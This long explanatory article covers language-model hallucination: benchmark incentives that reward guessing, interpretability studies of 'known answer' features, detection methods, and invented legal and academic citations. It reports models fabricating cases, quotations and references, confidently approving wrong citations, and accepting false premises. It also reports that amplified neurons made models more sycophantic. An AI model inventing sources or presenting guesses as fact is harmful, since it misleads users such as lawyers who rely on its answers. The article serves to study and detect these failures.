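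Even a well-trained model loses some right answers by abstaining. Two runs of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA give a rough idea of how many. In the second run, when told always to guess, the model answered about 62 more questions out of every 100, getting about six of them right and 56 wrong. By abstaining in the first run, it therefore missed one right answer for every nine or ten errors it avoided. A lawyer, who has to check every answer, is better off with a model that abstains this way, although a quiz player would do better with one that guesses.

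### Are benchmarks really to blame?

A benchmark only measures a model after training, and in OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues concede that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that developers choose data, training methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, and so end up favouring models that guess. The *Nature* experiment supports only part of this argument. It shows that scoring models on accuracy makes a useful safeguard look bad, but it doesn't show how often developers have rejected one for that reason.

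A more direct explanation is that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers often uses the same right-or-wrong rule as the benchmarks. *TIAR* argues that this rule encourages guessing. The experiments with three-level rewards are better evidence, because the model's behaviour changes when the rule does. They also suggest that new public benchmarks would not be enough if developers kept the old rewards in training.

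Human preferences may also lead models to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a second model that scores answers during post-training, and it learns the same preference. Language models used as graders also tend to favour long answers, and they sometimes mark a fluent hallucination as correct. These biases would remain even if every leaderboard penalized errors. But Kalai and colleagues note that training on human preferences has reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so it could either increase or reduce falsehoods overall.

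Existing tests for hallucination haven't solved the problem because models lose points for abstaining on almost all other tests, so the few that reward it have little influence. Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of answers. A single test is enough to correct that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests.

The hardest result for the incentive theory to explain comes from the *Nature* experiment itself. When the instructions explicitly offered 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, all four models answered so many questions wrongly that, without the safeguard, they would have scored higher by refusing every one. Earlier training may have made the models prone to guess, or they may have been bad at estimating their chances of being right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Kalai and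 colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that abstains well on such tests may not do so in ordinary use.

### How current models score

At least one prominent ranking now includes a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis added this benchmark, its own AA-Omniscience, to version 4.0 of its main index of model ability and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks with binary grading, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

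The first version, which Jackson and colleagues released in November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and business. A program based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision. The right answer is Faulkner County, and the paper's example of a wrong one is Polk County. Models must answer from memory, without searching. The instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't state a penalty. Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

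The results come as three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

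Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Those figures are easy to misread because the hallucination rate counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. If Fable 5.2 gets 79% of all questions right and its net score is 67, then it gets about 12% wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. The same calculation for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025 gives about 49%, which makes the older model look slightly more reliable, although it answered 31% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers overall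 because it gets far more questions right, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it still guesses more than half the time.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% has the opposite problem. It means that the model gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the test questions, because the questions it failed to answer correctly can't outnumber the questions on the test, but it doesn't show how many the model got right. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. It can be easier for a small model to recognize which questions it can't answer. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little has to judge whether it has enough to answer.

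The net score combines knowledge and caution, but one wrong answer cancels only one right one. Many professional users would penalize mistakes more heavily. If Fable 5.2 gave the same answers but lost 3 points for each wrong one, its score would be 79 − 36, or 43. With a penalty of 9 points, it would score 79 − 108, or −29, which is worse than the 0 it would get by refusing every question. A firm that needs 90% confidence, which corresponds to the penalty of 9, would therefore have to make the model abstain more often before relying on its memory.

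Artificial Analysis publishes charts that compare models within law and within business. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and GPT-5.1 in business, and no model led in all six fields. The company and the legal AI company Harvey also run a test of practical legal work, with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. The current version checks each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

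## What happens inside the network when a model invents an answer

A language model's network produces many intermediate values as it computes the next token, and researchers with access to the network can record and change them. Their experiments suggest that a model sometimes invents an answer because it recognizes a name, even though it lacks the fact the user asked for.

For each token, the network holds a list of numbers called a hidden state and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, small units called neurons add to the hidden state, and a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. One neuron usually serves several unrelated purposes, so researchers often instead study features, which are patterns of activity that each appear for one recognizable thing, such as a mention of basketball.

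### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a name the model didn't recognize, Michael Batkin. The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When the researchers instead asked which sport he plays, as a user would, the model replied that it was sorry but could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

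The chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features, apparently for any question, so the model refused by default. Features for unfamiliar names made that group more active. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated a "known answer" group, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

The researchers then changed the features directly. Turning up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Turning them down in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

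This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model refused. It also refused to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, without any intervention. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for that question, the model hallucinated.

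The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and one of them, turning up the "unfamiliar name" features, wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The work shows that this mechanism exists in one model, but not what share of that model's hallucinations it causes.

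Similar features exist in other models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to the fake names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", a supposed Beatles song. Another responded to the real names.

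When the researchers turned up the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. When they altered the weights so the network could no longer produce this feature, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers had found the features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Training a model to abstain therefore probably uses a recognition signal that pretraining already created.

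The "unknown" feature also interferes with finding facts. Parts of the attention mechanism use the hidden state at the end of the name to retrieve facts. Turning up the feature reduced this attention, even for a familiar name.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons linked to hallucination in six open models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the words that stated the answer, then fitted a formula that used as few neurons as possible to predict whether the answer was wrong.

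The predictions required fewer than one neuron in 1,000. On further trivia questions, they were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for predictions from the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Accuracy varied much more on questions about made-up subjects, such as the manufacturer of a non-existent medicine. It was 97% for Llama-3.3-70B but 43%, worse than chance, for Llama-3.1-8B.

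Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more compliant. They more often accepted false premises (for example, that cats have feathers), dropped correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons make models more likely to give users what they ask for, even when that means making something up. The same neurons predicted errors in the base models, which fits the theory that hallucination begins in pretraining.

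A retest gives more support to using neurons to predict errors than to the idea of special hallucination neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search for such neurons in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The selected neurons predicted errors very well on biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance on general web questions. Switching off nine of them in Gemma 3 lowered its trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons were switched off. The scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, so extra refusals may explain some of the drop.

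Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 across three sets of questions, 19 closely tracked other neurons that the formula had left out. None was selected for all three sets. The selected neurons are therefore useful for prediction, but many others would probably work as well.

### Missing facts and facts the model can't retrieve

A wrong answer can mean that the fact isn't in the weights, or that it is there but the question doesn't prompt the model to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

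To test whether a model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point just before the answer. The model then had to continue the passage or answer a question about what came next. If it was right more than half the time on either task, the fact counted as stored. A fact counted as known only if the model could also answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the passage. Two questions went in each direction, for example "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

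GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Such models failed the four-question test on 26–34% of the facts without reasoning, and on 11–12% with it. Greater size mainly helped models store facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, failed to store 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%. As size increased, a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that the model had stored.

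Rare facts were harder to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Among the stored facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Stored facts were also harder to recall when the question reversed the order of the original text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them in the original order and 74% in reverse. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so models could recognize answers that they failed to produce.

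The gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as recalled only after four out of four. The facts also all come from Wikipedia, where even the least-visited pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an article. An obscure trial court ruling may be missing from the weights, and a client's invoice almost certainly is. Reasoning is unlikely to help with missing facts. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

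### Why reasoning helps, and how it can mislead

A question like the one about Oasis requires no deduction, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One way reasoning helps is by giving the model extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a checked version of SimpleQA, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. More filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens on this test, and it never matched real reasoning when the model had many tries at each question.

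The other reason is that related facts help the model find the right one. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then removed the answer from the list and gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when given filler of the same length instead.

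But the model produces these helpful facts itself, and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a web search. When all the facts in the reasoning were right, 41.4% of the final answers were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose reasoning included at least one fact and no false ones would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%.

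Models don't always reason in the way that helps recall most. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found this by comparing four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. It proposes training models with reinforcement learning to improve their recall.

### Probes on hidden states

If hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, a program could use them to warn the user. Such a program is called a probe. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability that an answer is hallucinated:

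p = σ(w · h)

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and w is a list of weights that researchers fit using answers already marked right or wrong. The probe multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. A probe can run before or after the model writes its answer.

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

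Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, which may or may not be the right fact. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may say that Obama was born there instead of in Honolulu. (The paper's example of a true statement based on the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. Obama taught there.)

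To separate errors that came from an association with the subject from errors with little connection to it, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In Llama 3 8B, detectors scored 0.86–0.93 on the unconnected errors but only 0.48–0.69 on the association errors. Training the model to refuse had the same weakness, with refusal rates of 82% for unconnected errors and 33% for association errors. Association errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular ones. The Karpathy answer looks like an association error, which a probe could easily miss.

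A probe's performance also depends on the material used to fit it. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found that probes still have difficulty with statements that models wrote themselves. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see its hidden states, so *Grounding Probes* (2026) feeds the finished text to a second, open model and probes that model instead. The study's training and test examples followed the same annotation rules, so good results could partly mean that the probe had learned the annotators' habits.

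### Grouping answers by meaning

Another method needs only the model's answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers disagreed in meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The version given in *HalluScan* (2026) needs only the share p of answers in each group:

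semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × log p)

Suppose a user asks a model ten times where a company is incorporated. Six answers mean Delaware, in wordings such as "Delaware" and "It's a Delaware corporation". Three mean Nevada and one means New York. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so with logarithms to base 2 the semantic entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers meant Delaware, the entropy would be zero. If all ten were worded differently, a method that compared only wording would give 3.3 bits whether or not they all meant Delaware.

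Across 30 combinations of tasks and 2023 models such as Llama 2, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both entropy without grouping and a probe. The grouping sometimes went wrong. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers about the launch of a television service, which raised a false alarm.

### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy is also zero when all ten answers are wrong in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't catch such errors, and later work shows how much this matters. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, every method did worse on the repeated errors:

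| Detection method | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe fitted on other questions from the same set | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Reinforcement learning may add to the problem because it can make a model's answers vary less.

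A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. The best results came from a larger second model from a different developer.

Repeated errors are especially common in some financial work. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that for 39% to 99% of hallucinated responses, depending on the dataset, all the samples had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. The share was lowest on a set of ambiguous questions and highest on financial summaries. Token probabilities often still showed some uncertainty, but in 21–56% of these cases they showed less than for a typical correct response.

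## How a model puts together a citation to a source that does not exist

American lawyers cite court decisions in a standard form set out in the *Bluebook*, a citation manual. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, explains the parts using a 2003 decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*. After the parties' names comes "217 F.R.D. 309, 322". F.R.D. is the reporter, the published series that contains the opinion, and 217 is the volume. The opinion starts on page 309, and the lawyer is relying on page 322, known as the pinpoint page. The citation ends with the court and the year in brackets. The court here, a federal trial court in New York, is shortened to "S.D.N.Y."

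### An invented case, part by part

Suppose a user asks for a federal appeals decision from about 1990 on whether a Minnesota trucking company is liable for an accident involving a tired driver. The model answers with this citation, which is invented for the example:

*Halvorsen v. Tri-County Freight Lines, Inc.*, 947 F.2d 1183, 1187 (8th Cir. 1991)

| Next part | Why it is likely at this point |
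|---|---|
| Halvorsen | Case names often start with a surname, and this one suits Minnesota |
| v. | It usually follows the first party's name |
| Tri-County Freight Lines, Inc. | The question is about a trucking company |
| 947 | A volume number follows the names, and volumes in the 940s contain decisions from 1991 |
| F.2d | This series published federal appeals decisions at the time |
| 1183, 1187 | Volumes have well over 1,000 pages, and the pinpoint page comes soon after the first page |
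| 8th Cir. | Minnesota belongs to the Eighth Circuit |
| 1991 | The year fits the volume |

A name or number may take several tokens, but the process is the same. Every part fits the text before it, but the program never checks that the parts belong to one case, so it can give page 1183 of that volume for *Halvorsen* even though the case does not appear there.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give a real example from a ChatGPT model: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The volume, court and year fit together, but page 348 belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

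The same process gives the right citation for a famous case. *Brown v. Board of Education* is followed by "347 U.S. 483" in so many documents that a model can give each number a probability close to 1. The model may have learned only the year of an obscure appeals decision. If that year's decisions fill 30 volumes of 1,500 pages each, there are 45,000 possible combinations of volume and page. The model still writes one of them, because a number nearly always comes next, and the result looks as definite as the citation to *Brown*.

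A model learns the citation format from every citation in its training text, but it learns a particular case's page number only from citations to that case. An obscure ruling may be cited once or never, like the birthdays in the theory of pretraining.

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues gave four models from 2023 the names and citations of real federal cases and asked which court had decided each one. Only Supreme Court opinions appear in the series abbreviated "U.S.", so the abbreviation alone identifies the court, and GPT-4 made virtually no errors for those cases. It was wrong 49% of the time for appeals decisions, whose series covers 13 courts, and 83% of the time for trial court decisions, whose series covers 94.

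The finer rules of citation form are harder for models to learn. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dahl in which models reached only 77% accuracy on *Bluebook* citations, even with the rules in the prompt.

### Five kinds of error

Citation errors can take anywhere from seconds to hours to find. The first four examples below come from court filings that Liu and colleagues collected. The last is a well-known overruled case.

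| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Look up the case |
| Real source, wrong details | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Compare each detail with the record |
| Invented quotation | A sentence about courts' power "to police themselves", missing from the cited *Chambers v. NASCO* | Search the opinion for the words |
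| Real source that doesn't support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about defamation claims that it doesn't discuss | Read the opinion |
| Authority since overruled | *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), overruled in 2003 | Check what later courts did |

The last error is easy to miss because everything about the citation can be correct, including its account of what the opinion says. CourtListener, a large free database of American opinions, doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. A failed search there also doesn't prove that a case is invented. In a test by Liu and colleagues, 132 correct citations returned no result, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false.

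The order of difficulty is somewhat different for software. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 check the excerpts with search tools. It found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of the wrong pinpoint pages, partly because many of the opinions it retrieved had no page numbers.

Verma gave models the text of the cited page and they still missed many wrong pinpoint pages, so missing page numbers can't be the whole explanation. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the errors. When he changed only the pinpoint page, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept any page on a related topic.

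### How often models get legal citations wrong

Dahl and colleagues are often cited for error rates ranging from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These rates measure wrong answers to questions about real cases, such as who wrote the opinion, so they don't show how often models invent cases. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts and ran more than 800,000 queries.

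When asked for a case's citation, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a wrong one for 62% of Supreme Court cases, 73% of appeals cases and 61% of trial court cases. The trial court error rate is misleadingly low because the model declined to answer 39% of those questions. It gave the right citation for about 28% of Supreme Court cases, 2% of appeals cases and 0.4% of trial court cases.

Among Supreme Court cases, too, three of the four models made errors much less often on the most prominent tenth. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the circuits that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's reputation does not reliably predict how accurate the models will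 be.

More recent models invent fewer citations, though progress hasn't been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had been the default in free ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the volume and page. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o (mid-2024), but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The count excludes false quotations and misrepresented holdings.

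Even a low error rate matters in a long document. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also put more citations in each document, and the cases they cite are less well known than those GPT-3.5 cited and take longer to check.

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, set a much harder task. They described legal problems from 1,000 real opinions and asked 21 models to name, from memory, the authorities the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. A real and relevant case scored nothing if that court hadn't cited it, so a score of 7 doesn't mean that 93% of the citations were invented. The more worrying result is that the models rarely declined to answer. For 20 of the 21, at least 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific authority.

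Telling models not to guess reduced the share of low-scoring answers that named an authority from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. Neither model got noticeably more citations right.

### Academic references

Models invent academic references in the same way. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models released between January and May 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Fifty of the passages had been published with an invented reference, which may have made the task harder than usual. The models rarely repeated those references and generally invented new ones.

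Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Claude Opus 4.6 was most often correct in every detail, at 54.6%.

Among references to real papers that had a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Models typically gave the right first author and invented the rest. The other names may be harder to learn because later citations often shorten the list to the first author and "et al." One model gave the exact title of a paper on heart disease with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

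Models are less likely to fabricate citations on familiar topics. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less well-known disorders.

Web search doesn't stop models from making citation errors. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and authors for each of 931 real papers and asked for full reference entries. With search on, 83.6% of the individual details were right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely right. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory. Every paper existed, so the test measured only errors in the details. *GhostCite* (2026) measured invalid citations,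 found rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, and found that online search had no consistent effect.

Many invented references reach print. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in one year. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

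The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in the indexes have always made some references impossible to match, so the researchers counted only the increase over the rate before chatbots became common. They estimated that four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, the rate ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology archive bioRxiv to 1.91% on the social science archive SSRN.

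Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so a reader who spot-checks two or three will probably miss them. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85% of the invented references were still there after review. When an invented reference named real people, they had on average 69% more publications than the people named in comparable genuine references. A well-known name is a likely next token, and it also makes a reference look trustworthy.

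### Asking the model whether the case is real

A user who doubts a citation may ask the same model to confirm it. The model answers from the same weights that produced the citation, so if those weights contain no record of the case, asking again doesn't add one.

Dahl and colleagues tested this with made-up cases such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". GPT-3.5 accepted 66% of the fake Supreme Court cases and 97% of the fake trial court cases. It also accepted nearly all the real ones, so if half the trial court cases on a list were fake, a "yes" from GPT-3.5 would raise the chance that a case was real only from 50% to 51%.

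GPT-4 did much better, accepting under 7% of the fake cases at every level, although it also rejected 17–24% of the real ones. On the same list, its "yes" would raise the chance that a case is real to 93%. But the researchers had invented the fake cases themselves. A case the model invented is harder for it to detect, because it consists of parts to which the model already gave a fairly high probability. Self-checks of this kind also worked poorly in the research on repeated errors.

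Newer models can also look better at checking citations than they are. Chen and colleagues asked models to find and correct citation errors, and 16 of the 21 scored between 41 and 48 out of 100. Under the scoring rules, a model that reported an error every time and never gave the right correction would score 40.

A detailed explanation from the model isn't proof either. In one of Verma's tests, a passage quoted *In re Trump Casino* but cited the wrong page, which was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 was given that page and still approved the citation, quoting a sentence that it claimed the case "explicitly says" but that wasn't on the page. Asking the model for the full opinion is no safer, since it can generate that too, as ChatGPT did in *Mata v. Avianca*.

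### Questions that assume something false

A user can also accidentally prompt a model to invent an answer. Dahl and colleagues asked models in what year certain Supreme Court cases had been overruled, although none had been. GPT-4 answered as if the cases had been overruled 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and PaLM 2 every time. When asked about a dissent by a justice who hadn't dissented, GPT-4 answered as if the justice had 69% of the time.

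In ordinary text, people usually answer a question about the year of an event with a year, and much less often correct the question. Post-training that rewards helpful-sounding answers can strengthen a model's tendency to follow this pattern, as amplifying the "hallucination neurons" did.

Llama 2 almost never accepted the premise, but in many of the questions about dissents this was because it wrongly denied that a real case or justice existed. All four models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. A lawyer can still avoid putting a false premise in the question by asking whether a case has been overruled instead of when, and then looking up the answer.

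## What changes when the tool searches real documents

A model that checks a citation from memory has no new information, but a search of real court decisions can show whether the case exists. Many legal research tools now search before the model writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research, and both sell RAG tools.

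Retrieval lets the model consult documents when it answers, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. If a user asks when a court decided an obscure case, the model can copy the year from the record rather than generate a likely one. Invented cases become much rarer, but the model can still cite the wrong case or misread the right one.

### From question to answer

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of three commercial tools with the documents each one retrieved. Its examples show what can go wrong at each step.

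The tool first turns the question into a search, often by converting the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In one test, the question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depends on the law of negligence, which a lawyer would have identified as the issue before searching, but Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

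Next, the tool ranks passages by how closely their numbers match the question's, but passages with similar wording can concern different law. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When they asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case called *Luther v. Locke*.

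The tool then places the best passages in the model's input with the question. A passage may lack a crucial part of the opinion. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. It also described a Missouri ban on camping on state land, citing the decision that had struck down the ban. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents the tools retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they couldn't tell whether the model had lacked the crucial sentences or failed to use them.

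Finally, the model writes the answer and the tool links it to sources. The model can attribute a party's words to the court. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court noted that the company behind the game Second Life had promised to recognize players' intellectual property. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that the court itself had recognized it. In another answer, the Westlaw tool reported that a court had found a federal statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. The answer can also include material that isn't in any retrieved document, as when the same tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

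A missing citation can be a sign that a statement is wrong. The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as overruled. If so, readers would have the most trouble checking the statements most likely to be wrong.

### How often the 2024 tools were wrong

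The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on how badly the tools answered them. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The tests ran between March and May 2024.

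People with legal training graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted it as accurate if it was correct and had valid sources, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but cited nothing for its main points. To check the grading, another person graded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85% of them.

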